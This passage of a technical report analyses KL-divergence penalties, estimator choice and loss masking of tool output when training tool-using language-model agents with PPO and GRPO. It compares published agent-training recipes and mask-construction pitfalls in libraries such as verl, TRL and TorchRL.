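The KL over the whole output equals the masked sum if $\pi_\theta(y \mid x;\mathcal{R})$ means the probability that the model and the search engine together produce $y$. Retrieved tokens then have the same probability under the policy and the reference model, so by the chain rule they add nothing to the KL. Jin and colleagues support this reading of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x;\mathcal{R})$ by describing it as the policy interleaved with $\mathcal{R}$.

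Reading the expression as the product of the language model's predicted probabilities for every token in $y$ would treat the model as writing its own search results, which isn't how the trajectories arise. Under that reading, the mask would remove nonzero terms. The paper also mistakenly describes the outputs as samples from the reference policy in the text after the formula. The formula itself draws them from $\pi_\theta$, as the chain rule requires.

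### Estimating the divergence from a single token

An exact next-token KL is a sum over the entire vocabulary. Trainers usually estimate it from the one token that the policy sampled, using the ratio $r = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})/\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$. The three common estimators come from a blog post by John Schulman, the lead author of PPO:

$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \log r.$$

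GRPO uses $k_3$. In the example from the first section, the policy gives two continuations probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the reference model gives each 0.5, and the true divergence is 0.193 nats. If the policy samples the likelier token, $k_1$ is 0.470 and $k_3$ is 0.095. If it samples the other, $k_1$ is −0.916 and $k_3$ is 0.584. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, both average to the true divergence. Many trainers prefer $k_3$ because its values are closer together than those of $k_1$ and never negative. The average of $k_2$ is 0.172, slightly below the true divergence.

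These averages are correct because the policy samples the token. By definition, the average of $-\log r$ over the policy's samples is the KL divergence. The extra part of $k_3$, $r - 1$, averages zero because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} = 1.$$

### What an unmasked KL term would measure

At an observation position the token comes from $P$, so neither step works. Suppose the search engine always returns "Britney" at some position, the policy gives that word a probability of 0.2, and the reference model gives it 0.4. The ratio is 2, and

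$$k_3 = 2 - 1 - \ln 2 = 0.307.$$

The true contribution to the trajectory KL is zero. The estimate of 0.307 also differs from the divergence between the two models' predictions, which is $0.2 \ln 0.5 + 0.8 \ln \frac{0.8}{0.6} = 0.092$ nats if only one other word is possible. Collecting more trajectories doesn't help, because the search engine returns the same word each time and the estimate stays at 0.307.

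$k_3$ measures how far the policy's probability for this piece of tool text has moved from the reference model's. It is zero only when the two probabilities are equal, so it penalises the policy even for predicting the text better. If training had raised the policy's probability for "Britney" from 0.2 to 0.4 while the reference model's stayed at 0.2, $k_3$ would be 0.193, and minimising it would push the policy's probability back down.

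When a trainer places one of these estimators in the loss, its gradient is a multiple of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$. The multiple is 1 for $k_1$, $-\log r$ for $k_2$ and $1 - r$ for $k_3$. The effects on an unmasked observation token differ:

| Estimator | Value when the policy gives 0.2 and the reference model 0.4 | Effect of minimising it on an observation token |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | −0.693 | Lowers the token's probability, whatever the reference model predicts |
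| $k_2$ | 0.240 | Moves the token's probability towards the reference model's |
| $k_3$ | 0.307 | Moves it towards the reference model's, with a much stronger push when the policy's is far lower |

The first row is the most harmful. The gradient of $k_1$ averages zero on tokens that the policy samples, so there it only adds noise. On tool text the average isn't zero, and training would steadily make the model worse at predicting search results.

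$k_3$ is risky when the ratio is large. If the policy gives a token probability 0.001 and the reference model gives it 0.1, the ratio is 100 and $k_3$ is 94.4, about thirty times the budget of 3 nats in the worked example. The policy would sample that token only about once in a thousand tries, but a tool can return it on every call. Large ratios cause trouble even without tools. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports rare, extreme spikes in $k_3$ and its gradient that derailed training, whereas runs with $k_2$ stayed smooth. Those experiments used diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right, so they show that the failure can happen but not how often it would happen with an agent.

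Even without spikes, the observation tokens would dominate the total. If $k_3$ also averaged 0.02 over the 850 passage tokens, it would add 17 nats to the 3 nats from the model's own tokens. Most of the penalty would then apply to the model's predictions of encyclopedia text. A developer who wants to preserve those predictions could use a separate penalty that sums over the vocabulary and has its own coefficient.

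### KL in the reward and KL in the loss

Masking settles which tokens enter the KL term. The trainer must also decide where to put it, and for an agent that choice affects whether a tool call pays for what happens after it. The gradient of the trajectory KL is

$$\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_{t:\,m_t=1} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \sum_{\substack{s \ge t\\ m_s=1}} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_s \mid y_{<s})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_s \mid y_{<s})}\right].$$

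The gradient of the masked KL term has the form of a policy gradient with log ratios in place of rewards. Each model-written token is weighted by the sum of its own log ratio and those of all later model-written tokens. Earlier log ratios drop out, as earlier rewards do in the policy gradient.

When the KL term is in the reward, the trainer subtracts $\beta k_1$ from the reward at each model-written token and treats it as a constant. The ordinary policy gradient then passes later penalties back to earlier tokens, which reproduces the formula. When the term is in the loss, the trainer differentiates each token's estimate directly. Automatic differentiation treats the sampled tokens as given, so the gradient leaves out how changing a query's probability affects the divergence that follows it.

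Suppose the policy and the reference model each choose query A or query B with probability 0.5. Query A returns a table. The policy has learned to summarise it in a new way, which diverges from the reference model by 2 nats. Query B returns prose, which both models handle identically. If $q$ is the policy's probability of choosing A, the trajectory KL is $2q$ plus the divergence at the query. The derivative of the trajectory KL with respect to $q$ is 2 at $q = 0.5$.

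A penalty in the reward gives that derivative, since A contributes $q \cdot 2 \cdot \frac{1}{q} = 2$ and B contributes nothing. With a coefficient of 0.001, A is worth choosing only if it earns at least 0.002 more reward than B. For a penalty in the loss, the ratio at the query is 1, so the gradients of $k_2$ and $k_3$ there are zero. The penalty then pulls the summary back towards the reference model's style but does not affect the choice of query. One token seldom changes the context this much in ordinary text, but a ten-token query can add hundreds of tokens that the model then discusses.

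The choice of estimator also changes the gradient at the token itself. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) and Tang and Munos derive the same results for a penalty in the loss. Differentiating $k_1$ gives zero on average. Differentiating $k_2$ gives the correct gradient of the next-token KL, even though $k_2$ is a biased estimate of its value. Differentiating $k_3$ gives the gradient of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, with the two models swapped. Papers disagree on which direction to call "reverse KL", so the order of the arguments is more reliable than the name.

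The swap matters most when the policy adopts an action that the reference model almost never takes. Suppose the reference model would write a certain command one time in a million, and a terminal agent starts to write it half the time. If all other actions are grouped into a single alternative, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is 6.2 nats and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ is 0.69. If the reference model's probability were one in a billion, the first figure would rise to 9.7 and the second would stay at 0.69. A $k_3$ loss therefore does comparatively little to discourage actions that the reference model almost never takes, and more to make the agent keep some probability on whatever the reference model would normally do.

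Making several updates on one batch adds another bias, because after the first update the tokens come from an older policy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) finds that $k_2$ in the loss is then biased too, though generally less than $k_1$ or $k_3$, and proposes a combination that has the value of $k_3$ and the gradient of $k_2$. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, cite an alternative that multiplies each estimate by the token's importance ratio before differentiating. This corrects the gradient for the token itself but still omits a query's effect on later divergence.

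### Experiments on the placement of the KL term

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with $k_1$ or $k_3$, each in the reward or in the loss, and with coefficients from 0.05 to 1. Their results follow the theory fairly closely:

- $k_1$ in the reward, the only one of the four with an unbiased gradient, trained stably and gave the best test scores.
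- $k_3$ in the loss was also stable but scored lower.
- $k_1$ in the loss became unstable at several coefficients, as a term that adds only noise might.
- $k_3$ in the reward collapsed, partly or completely, at every coefficient.

The derivation in Shah and colleagues' appendix helps to explain the collapse. With $k_3$ in the reward, the gradient equals the correct one minus the gradient of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ at each position. Near the reference model the two directions of KL are almost equal, so their gradients nearly cancel, and the penalty does little to move a token's probability back toward the reference. When they put $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient, the model outperformed the one with $k_3$ in the loss alone.

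At a coefficient of 0.05, moving from $k_3$ in the loss to $k_1$ in the reward gave Qwen an average relative improvement of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training domain. Llama improved more on mathematics (16%) than on science (4%). Shah and colleagues also measured entropy and divergence during training but could not use these measurements to explain the gap.

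Tang and Munos tested the effect of later divergence more directly by training an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one, minimising only the KL divergence. Gradients that included each token's effect on later divergence reduced the KL faster than the best method that treated tokens separately, while the $k_3$ loss barely reduced it. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama for reward on mathematics with a KL coefficient of 0.001, the $k_3$ loss and a correct gradient gave similar reward at the same divergence. They suggest that the policy had stayed so close to the reference model that the direction of the KL hardly mattered.

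Training an agent with Search-R1's coefficient resembles that last experiment more than the others. Shah and colleagues' main comparison used coefficients 50 to 1,000 times larger, which give a biased gradient far more influence. Neither team gave its models tools, so neither measured how much a query's effect on later divergence matters when the query brings in pages of new text. In theory, putting $k_1$ in the reward is the better way to control the trajectory KL, but the size of the benefit for agents is unknown.

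GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can magnify small differences in the KL penalty. Suppose both attempts in a group of two succeed, with divergences of 3 and 5 nats. After the penalty, their rewards are 0.997 and 0.995. After normalisation, their advantages are almost the same as if one had succeeded and the other had failed. A trainer who puts the KL term in the reward can avoid this by leaving out the division. Shah and colleagues did so in their main experiments, where they compared each reward with the average of the other attempts.

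### An unmasked penalty in the reward pays for badly predicted text

Putting the KL term in the reward makes the mask more important, because a mistake there changes what the agent is paid to do. Suppose a trainer masks the policy-gradient loss correctly but sums $k_1$ over all tokens when it computes the penalty. Each observation token then adds

$$-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(o \mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o \mid h)}$$

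to the reward, where $o$ is the token and $h$ its history. This amount is positive whenever the policy gives the token a lower probability than the reference model does. With 0.2 and 0.4, the agent earns a bonus of $0.693\beta$ for retrieving a word that it now predicts half as well.

The policy gradient credits such bonuses to the query that fetched the text. In the worked example, the second query returns 420 tokens. If the policy's log-probability for them is on average 0.1 nats below the reference model's, the bonus is 42 nats, or 0.042 of reward at a coefficient of 0.001. That is fourteen times the legitimate penalty of 0.003 for the entire episode, and it grows with the amount of text retrieved. Passages that the policy predicts better than the reference model does would lower its reward at the same rate. The agent would therefore have an incentive to search for text it has become worse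 at predicting, whether or not that text helps answer the question.

The masked policy-gradient loss has no term that keeps those predictions accurate, so they can drift in either direction as training changes the shared weights. Replacing $k_1$ with $k_3$ would remove the bonus, since $k_3$ is never negative, but it would penalize the agent for retrieving any text on which its predictions had changed. The damage also depends on how the trainer computes advantages. A GAE recursion that skips observation positions discards the rewards placed there, while a method that first sums the reward over the whole trajectory, as GRPO does, passes the full 0.042 to every token the model wrote.

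## Do published agent-training recipes still use a KL term, and how large is it?

Two of six published recipes for training agents report a positive KL coefficient, neither above 0.001. Three others train without a KL penalty, at least by default, and the sixth omits the term from the loss it gives for tool use. All six exclude tool output from the policy-gradient loss.

### Six recipes side by side

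Three of the recipes have not appeared earlier in this report. *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write and run code while solving competition mathematics problems. *Tool-Star* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters to combine a search engine, a web browser and a code interpreter. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) trained terminal agents with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It also added a loss for predicting terminal output, which a later section covers. The table describes only ECHO's policy-gradient loss.

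| Recipe | Date | Tools | Algorithm | Masked from the policy-gradient loss | KL term masked too? | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, Jin and colleagues | March 2025 | Wikipedia search | PPO and GRPO | Retrieved passages | Yes, stated for GRPO | 0.001 |
| R1-Searcher, Song and colleagues | March 2025 | Wikipedia search | REINFORCE++, which has no critic | Retrieved documents | Yes, by implication | 0 for Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, 0.0001 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
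| ReTool, Feng and colleagues | April 2025 | Code interpreter | PPO | Interpreter output, including error messages | No active KL term | 0 |
| Tool-Star, Dong and colleagues | 2025 | Search, browser, code interpreter | GRPO, with rounds of preference training | All tool results | No active KL term | 0 |
| VerlTool, Jiang and colleagues | 2025 | Code, search, SQL, image tools, terminal | GRPO and its variant DAPO | Observation tokens | No KL term in the tool-use loss | None listed |
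| ECHO, Shrivastava and colleagues | May 2026 | Terminal | GRPO | Terminal output and harness warnings | No KL term by default | No penalty "unless noted" |

Jin and colleagues mention masking the KL loss only in their description of GRPO. Their main results use PPO with the same KL coefficient, but their PPO formula has no KL term, so it is unclear whether the mask also covers a penalty in the reward. An unmasked penalty there would encourage the agent to retrieve text it predicts badly. Song and colleagues write that their loss involves the reward, the KL divergence and the advantages, and that the mask keeps document tokens from influencing it. This implies that the KL term was masked in their Llama run, the only run with a positive KL coefficient.

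A KL term in a paper's formula is weak evidence that training used one. Dong and colleagues include the term in their GRPO objective, but their appendix gives its coefficient as zero. Jiang and colleagues include it in their general objective but not in their loss for tool use, and their table of training settings has no entry for it. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), which masks retrieved text, still includes a KL term in its GRPO formula.

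The six recipes cover models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. They don't settle what the developers of the largest agents do.

### How much a coefficient of 0.001 restrains the policy

A simple case gives a lower bound on what success costs in KL divergence. Suppose the reference model solves a task with probability $s$, and its tools always return the same output for the same call. Now take a policy that produces only the reference model's successful trajectories, in their original proportions. Each of them is $1/s$ times as likely as before, so the trajectory KL is

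$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \ln\frac{1}{s}.$$

If the reference model succeeds 20% of the time, reaching perfect success takes a KL divergence of 1.6 nats. With a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty is 0.0016, compared with a gain in expected reward of 0.8. Even if the reference model succeeded only once in a million attempts, the penalty would be 0.014. The coefficient would have to be about 0.5 to cancel the gain in the 20% case.

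Real policies diverge further than this minimum because training also changes wording and habits unrelated to success. The penalty grows with response length too. A response with 6,000 model-written tokens and an average divergence of 0.02 nats per token has a total divergence of 120 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.12 at a coefficient of 0.001. That is large enough to matter when two strategies have similar success rates.

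A small KL coefficient therefore mainly affects choices that make little difference to the reward. If two queries retrieve the same passages, the KL term favours the one the reference model is more likely to write. The reward outweighs the penalty when one query leads to the right answer noticeably more often.

The same KL coefficient can also have different effects in different recipes. Jin and colleagues reward a correct answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0, while Feng and colleagues use 1 and −1. The gap between the two rewards is twice as large in the second recipe, so a given coefficient would have half as much weight relative to it. GRPO also changes the balance when it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\sigma$. If the KL term is in the loss, this has the same effect as keeping the original reward scale and using a coefficient of $\beta\sigma$. With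 rewards of 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is about 0.25 when one of 16 attempts succeeds, so a coefficient of 0.001 acts like 0.00025.

If every attempt in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and only a KL term in the loss can update the policy. That term pulls the policy back towards the reference model on tasks the policy has yet to solve. Such groups are common in hard environments. Shrivastava and colleagues sampled 16 attempts per task and report that often fewer than 15% of their 8-billion-parameter model's attempts succeeded. On a task with a 5% success rate, 44% of groups of 16 would contain no successes.

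### Reasons for dropping or keeping the term

Teams have cited stability as a reason both to keep the KL term and to drop it. Jin and colleagues keep it because it holds the policy close to the reference model, which they say promotes stable training. Dong and colleagues set its coefficient to zero "to stabilize training". Neither team's ablations vary the coefficient, so neither team tested its claim directly.

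Both claims are plausible. A KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from the reference model into repetitive or malformed text. But GRPO's estimator for that penalty, $k_3$, is prone to spikes, and dropping the term removes that source of sudden large gradients.

The search experiments show that a KL coefficient of 0.001 does not guarantee stability. Jin and colleagues used it for both PPO and GRPO, but reward eventually collapsed in their GRPO runs while their PPO runs stayed stable. The two algorithms compute advantages differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the KL term. When they reduced the GRPO group size from five attempts per question to one, training became more stable and the 7-billion-parameter base model's average score across seven benchmarks rose from 35.0% to 41.0%. They also saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and resumed from the last stable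 one if a run diverged.

Dong and colleagues plot the first 100 steps of training for two of their models. The KL divergence, reward and validation score all rise steadily, which they take as a sign of stability. The plot shows that a policy can move away from its reference model while it improves. But there is no matching run with a positive KL coefficient. The models had also already learned basic tool use from about 54,000 supervised examples, which probably made the start of reinforcement learning smoother.

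A more practical reason to drop the term is to save memory and computation. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 32-billion-parameter reference model take up 64 gigabytes. The reference model must also process the whole trajectory. In the worked example from the first section, it would process 1,000 tokens after the prompt to score 150 of them, because masked tool output is still part of its input.

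Setting the KL coefficient to zero removes the overhead of the reference model only if the trainer also stops running it. Recording the KL divergence, as Dong and colleagues did, still requires the reference model's probabilities. This can be worthwhile because the KL divergence shows drift from the reference model even when the loss doesn't penalise it.

Another argument for dropping the KL term is that a good agent may have to behave very differently from its starting checkpoint. When Feng and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning, its average response shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, while the amount of code in it grew almost fivefold. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 40.9% after supervised training to 67.0%. A strong KL penalty could have prevented much of this, but a coefficient of 0.001 probably would not have, because it penalizes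 rewarded changes so little.

The case for keeping the KL term is stronger when the starting model has abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Song and colleagues used no KL penalty for a base model and a coefficient of 0.0001 for an instruction-tuned model. One plausible reason is that the instruction-tuned model had more abilities to lose when trained on a narrow search task. Both did well on HotpotQA, where GPT-4o-mini judged 75.0% of the base model's answers correct and 74.6% of the instruction-tuned model's. Because the two runs started from different models, these scores are weak evidence about the penalty's effect.

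### Clipping limits each update but lets drift accumulate

PPO and GRPO still clip each update when the KL coefficient is zero. But the clipping is relative to $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, the policy that sampled the current batch, so the baseline changes with every batch. A KL term with a fixed reference model penalizes divergence from the same checkpoint throughout training.

Suppose the reference model writes a certain command with probability 0.01, and the reward consistently favours it. With a clip range of 0.2, each batch can reward an increase of up to 20%. After 22 such batches the probability is

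$$0.01 \times 1.2^{22} \approx 0.55.$$

Every step stays within the clip range, yet the command is now 55 times as likely as it was under the reference model. Jin and colleagues and Shrivastava and colleagues both trained for 500 steps, long enough for changes of this size to occur many times over. A trust region caps the divergence between the new policy and the one that sampled the batch. Because it also moves with the policy, it doesn't limit the total drift from the reference model either.

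Clipping may have no effect even within a batch. At the first update, the policy is still the one that sampled the data, so every ratio is 1 and there is nothing to clip. For five of their six tasks, Jiang and colleagues report sampling the same number of prompts per batch as they used per gradient update. If they used each batch once, they made only one update before sampling again, and clipping had no effect. For the search task, they sampled 512 prompts and updated on 64 at a time, which allows eight updates per batch, so clipping could affect the later ones.

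In such runs, the learning rate is the main limit on how fast the policy changes. Feng and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's gradient, with an initial learning rate of 10⁻⁶. A single update then typically changes a parameter by about that amount or less. Like clipping, a low learning rate limits updates without reference to the starting checkpoint, so it doesn't pull the policy back towards it.

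The term "reference model" can mean either a fixed KL anchor or the old policy that PPO uses for clipping. Feng and colleagues use it for $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ in their PPO formula and set the KL coefficient to zero. Their reference model therefore changes from batch to batch and serves only as the starting point for clipping. A recipe has a fixed anchor only if the reference model in its formula is a fixed checkpoint and the KL coefficient is positive.

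Dong and colleagues use a third kind of reference model. About every 50 steps of reinforcement learning, they switch to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two responses. DPO compares each response's probability with its probability under a frozen model. Their frozen model has already been through reinforcement learning, so DPO doesn't penalise the changes that training made before they froze the copy.

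Their DPO setting of $\beta = 0.3$ is also a different quantity from the KL coefficient in the table. It multiplies the gap between the two responses' log-probability ratios inside a sigmoid, so it controls how quickly the push to separate them fades as the gap grows. Once the gap favours the better response by 10 nats, the push is less than a tenth of its initial strength.

### What remains when the coefficient is zero

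When the KL coefficient is zero, the objective is the expected reward alone, with no penalty for diverging from a reference model. The loss mask then only determines which tokens receive credit or blame for the reward, and masking the KL term has no effect.

Setting the KL coefficient to zero removes the KL penalty on reasoning, tool calls and answers. A correctly masked KL term already excludes observation tokens, so removing it can affect predictions of tool output only through the shared weights.

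Shrivastava and colleagues measured models' cross-entropy on the terminal output in 2,168 trajectories that a larger model had generated. Ordinary GRPO training barely changed it, even though the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on held-out tasks rose from 34.2% to 54.9%. So masked training without a KL penalty need not damage a model's predictions of tool output. However, an average can hide changes that cancel out, and terminal tasks may differ from search.

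Without a KL term, a model keeps a useful habit only if the reward supports it or training happens not to change it. Jiang and colleagues found that a model with image tools stopped using them within a few training steps unless the reward encouraged their use. They added a bonus for using a tool whenever fewer than 30% of the responses to a question used one. If the share was 10%, each response that used a tool earned an extra 0.1 in reward. The model trained with this bonus and a small penalty for excessive tool use scored 82.7% on a visual search benchmark, compared with 78.8% for one rewarded only for correct answers.

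A KL coefficient of 0.001 would have been a poor substitute for that bonus. If the reference model used a tool in 30% of its responses and the policy never did, the KL divergence at that choice would be $\ln(1/0.7)$, or 0.36 nats. The penalty would be 0.00036, so even a slightly higher reward for answering without the tool would outweigh it.

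## How do training libraries build the mask, and where does it go wrong?

The reliable way to build a loss mask is to record which tokens the model generated as the episode runs. A trainer that reconstructs the mask from the text afterwards can include the wrong tokens in the loss, often without raising an error.

### Recording authorship during the episode

*Agentic RL* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's community blog, recommends keeping one running buffer of token ids, the integers that stand for tokens in the vocabulary. With a mask stored alongside, the procedure is:

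1. Put the prompt's ids in the buffer, with a 0 for each.
2. Sample the model's next turn. Append the sampled ids unchanged, with a 1 for each, and store the log-probabilities.
3. Decode a copy of the turn into text and look for a tool call. If there isn't one, stop.
4. Run the tool, convert its result and the surrounding chat markers into ids, and append them with a 0 for each. Then return to step 2.

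The program uses the decoded copy only to find and run the tool call, then discards it. In the worked example from the first section, the mask after the prompt is 45 ones, 430 zeros, 50 ones, 420 zeros and 55 ones.

In verl's *Agent Loop*, the harness returns the prompt ids, the response ids (including tool output), and a mask over the response. TRL, Hugging Face's training library, multiplies a completion mask by a tool mask to get its loss mask, according to the slides *From Responses To Trajectories*.

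The trainer also has to shift the mask together with the labels, because the mask applies to the token being predicted. Without this shift, the loss in the worked example includes tokens 46 and 526, the first tokens of the two blocks of passages, and leaves out tokens 476 and 946, the first tokens of the model's responses to those blocks.

### Which quantities each library masks

A trainer has to apply the mask to every quantity it computes per token. The table compares the GRPO and PPO code in verl with the GRPO losses in TRL and TorchRL.

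| Quantity | verl | TRL | TorchRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-gradient loss | Masked | Masked | Masked, with a choice of strategies |
| KL term in the loss | Masked | In the same per-token sum as the policy-gradient loss | Zero at masked positions, but averaged over all positions |
| KL term in the reward | Helper function takes no mask | Not part of this loss | Not part of this loss |
| Entropy bonus | Masked | Not part of this loss | Masked |
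| Advantage normalisation | Masked for PPO, per trajectory for GRPO | Per trajectory | Done before the loss |
| Loss denominator | Several options | Several options | Masked token count by default, except for the KL term |

verl computes the ratio of new to old policy probabilities at every position, then multiplies the losses by the mask. TorchRL (PyTorch, *Source code for torchrl.objectives.llm.grpo*) first sets both log-probabilities to zero at masked positions, which makes the ratio exactly 1 there. Both methods give the same gradients, but TorchRL averages its logged clip fraction over all positions, including the masked ones, which are never clipped. If clipping affected 10% of the model-written tokens in the worked example, the logged fraction would be at most 1.5%.

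TorchRL's default strategy, called "sft", excludes only the prompt. If a trainer stores an episode as one prompt and one long response, this default leaves the tool output in the loss. The "rlhf" strategy keeps only the assistant's tokens, but it isn't the default because the mask it needs may not exist.

**KL in the loss.** verl aggregates the KL term with the same mask as the policy-gradient loss, according to the code walk-through *PPO GRPO GSPO DAPO的Loss计算与代码实现*. It also caps each token's $k_3$ KL estimate at 10 and passes back no gradient above the cap, which limits the spikes that a rare token can cause. TRL puts both terms in one sum, although the KL coefficient defaults to zero, according to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation. XTuner divides the KL coefficient by the number of tokens that receive a gradient.

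TorchRL averages its KL penalty over every position, including masked ones, which count as zero. This is wrong for an agent because tool output dilutes the penalty. If the model wrote 150 of 1,000 tokens, the penalty is 0.15 times the average over the model's own tokens, so a coefficient of 0.001 acts like 0.00015. The prompt and any padding dilute it further. The policy-gradient loss is averaged over only the model's tokens, so longer tool output weakens the KL term relative to the reward.

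verl's helper function for putting the KL penalty in the reward subtracts the weighted log ratio at every position. It has no mask argument, so the calling code has to exclude the observation tokens. If it doesn't, verl's GRPO code would include the penalties on those tokens, while its GAE code would discard them.

Some trainers encourage exploration with an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading probability over many tokens. The model has nothing to explore in tool output, so the bonus would only make its predictions there less certain. TorchRL turns the bonus on by default with a coefficient of 0.01, so a user who leaves the "sft" strategy in place may also apply it to tool output.

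For PPO, verl normalises advantages by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, both calculated over model-written tokens only. For example, a successful trajectory might have 150 model-written tokens and 850 observation tokens, and a failed one 150 and 50. If every position has an advantage of +1 in the success and −1 in the failure, masked normalisation leaves those values unchanged. Including the observation tokens would raise the mean from 0 to 0.67 and change the two advantages to +0.45 and −2.24. GRPO normalises one score per trajectory, so the length of the tool output doesn't affect this step.

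All three libraries let the user choose between averaging the loss over tokens and averaging it within each trajectory first. TRL and verl can also divide the loss by a constant. Hugging Face recommends using the maximum completion length as the constant, which keeps the amount of tool output from changing a trajectory's weight.

A zero in the final mask can mark either tool output or a token the model wrote. TorchRL can drop model-written tokens whose probability has changed too much since sampling, and verl can reject tokens or trajectories for a similar mismatch. A developer who wants to check which tokens the model wrote therefore needs the mask from before these filters.

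### Decoding and re-encoding can move the mask

Many harnesses store the conversation as text messages, and the trainer retokenizes them all at the end of the episode. Because several token sequences can decode to the same text, the new tokens may differ from the ones the model sampled. *Agentic RL* gives the example of a model that samples "he" and "llo" as separate tokens where the tokenizer would encode "hello" as one.

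If the trainer keeps the mask from the original tokens, everything after the merged word shifts:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled tokens | he | llo | end of turn | tool: 4 | newline |
| Mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Re-encoded tokens | hello | end of turn | tool: 4 | newline | – |

The mask now puts a 1 on the tool's answer. Rebuilding the mask from the new text would correct its position, but the loss would still raise or lower the probability of "hello", a token the model never sampled. The stored log-probabilities for "he" and "llo" don't apply to "hello" either.

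Tool calls can also cause drift because harnesses parse them. A program may write the JSON arguments back with different spacing, order or capitalisation. The Chinese translation of verl's documentation page *Agent Loop* gives an example where the parser takes a tool call out of the middle of a sentence and stores it in a separate field, which loses the original token order. The page also reports finding such mismatches in both single-turn and multi-turn runs.

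*Agentic RL* describes the symptoms as occasional loss spikes and, eventually, an error about mismatched array shapes. It doesn't measure the effect on a finished agent's success rate. Its remedy is to "never re-encode tokens you've decoded", so step 3 of the procedure discards the text.

One code sample in verl's *Multi-turn Rollout Support* re-encodes each assistant message from text, when it should keep the tokens the model generated. It also adds a one to the mask for every token in the running list instead of only for the new tokens. If copied as written, the code would add 40 ones for a first message of 40 tokens and 50 more for a second message of 10, giving 90 mask values for 50 tokens. verl's agent loops keep the generated tokens, so they avoid the re-encoding.

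### Chat markers belong to whoever produced them

A chat template converts a list of messages into the exact format a model requires, with markers for the start and end of each turn. The model samples the end-of-turn marker, so that token gets a 1 in the mask. The marker that opens the model's next turn gets a 0 because the harness supplies it. In *Agentic RL*'s example, a calculator returns the single token "4", and the template wraps it in 17 others. All 18 should get a 0.

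To find those 18 tokens, the article's method renders a dummy conversation with and without the tool result and subtracts the shorter version from the longer one. This only works if adding a tool result leaves the earlier tokens unchanged. Of 19 model families tested, 18 met this condition. The exception was Qwen3, whose template adds an empty reasoning block to an assistant turn only when that turn comes last. Adding the tool result removes the block, so the subtraction also cuts off the start of the tool message. If the block takes four tokens, the message loses its first four. A one-line change to the template fixes this.

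The subtraction can lose a newline even for templates that pass. In the article's example, the template writes a newline after each end-of-turn marker, but the model's sampled turn stops at the marker. The shorter version includes that newline, so subtraction removes it and the program never appends it. Cutting the longer version right after the end-of-turn marker would keep it. verl's documentation lists such a missing newline as a fault that can occur without a run-time error. The mask is still correct, but the model trains on turn boundaries that won't occur in deployment.

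verl now checks for this before training starts. Each worker runs a few fixed conversations through the code that joins turns and compares every boundary with the template's own output. By default, any difference stops the run. Users can relax the check to ignore whitespace, which would also let the missing newline through.

Templates that delete old reasoning can also create a mismatch between training and deployment. Qwen3's template removes all reasoning before the last user message, but a buffer of sampled tokens keeps it. By default, verl keeps the reasoning both when it samples episodes and when it trains on them. An agent deployed with the template may therefore see shorter histories than it did in training. The verl developers say they are still evaluating the impact.

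### Harness messages that look like the model's own

After an invalid action, Search-R1 inserts the stock text "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." The mask definition that Jin and colleagues give doesn't cover this text, so whether it is masked depends on the code. A program that masks only the text between information tags would give these tokens ones and include them in the loss, while one that records whether the model generated each token would give them zeros.

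If the mask is 1 over the apology that the harness inserts, the loss weights those tokens by the episode's advantage. When the episode recovers and succeeds, training makes the model more likely to write the apology itself. When the episode fails, training makes the apology less likely, although the harness will insert it anyway. ECHO's recipe avoids the ambiguity by masking harness warnings along with terminal output.

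### Episodes that end too early

An episode can reach its length limit in the middle of a model turn. A running buffer needs no special handling for this, because the sampled tokens keep their mask value of 1 and the parser finds no complete tool call to run. The cutoff is harder to handle in a program that re-renders the conversation, because the program may rely on the missing end-of-turn marker to find where the next message starts.

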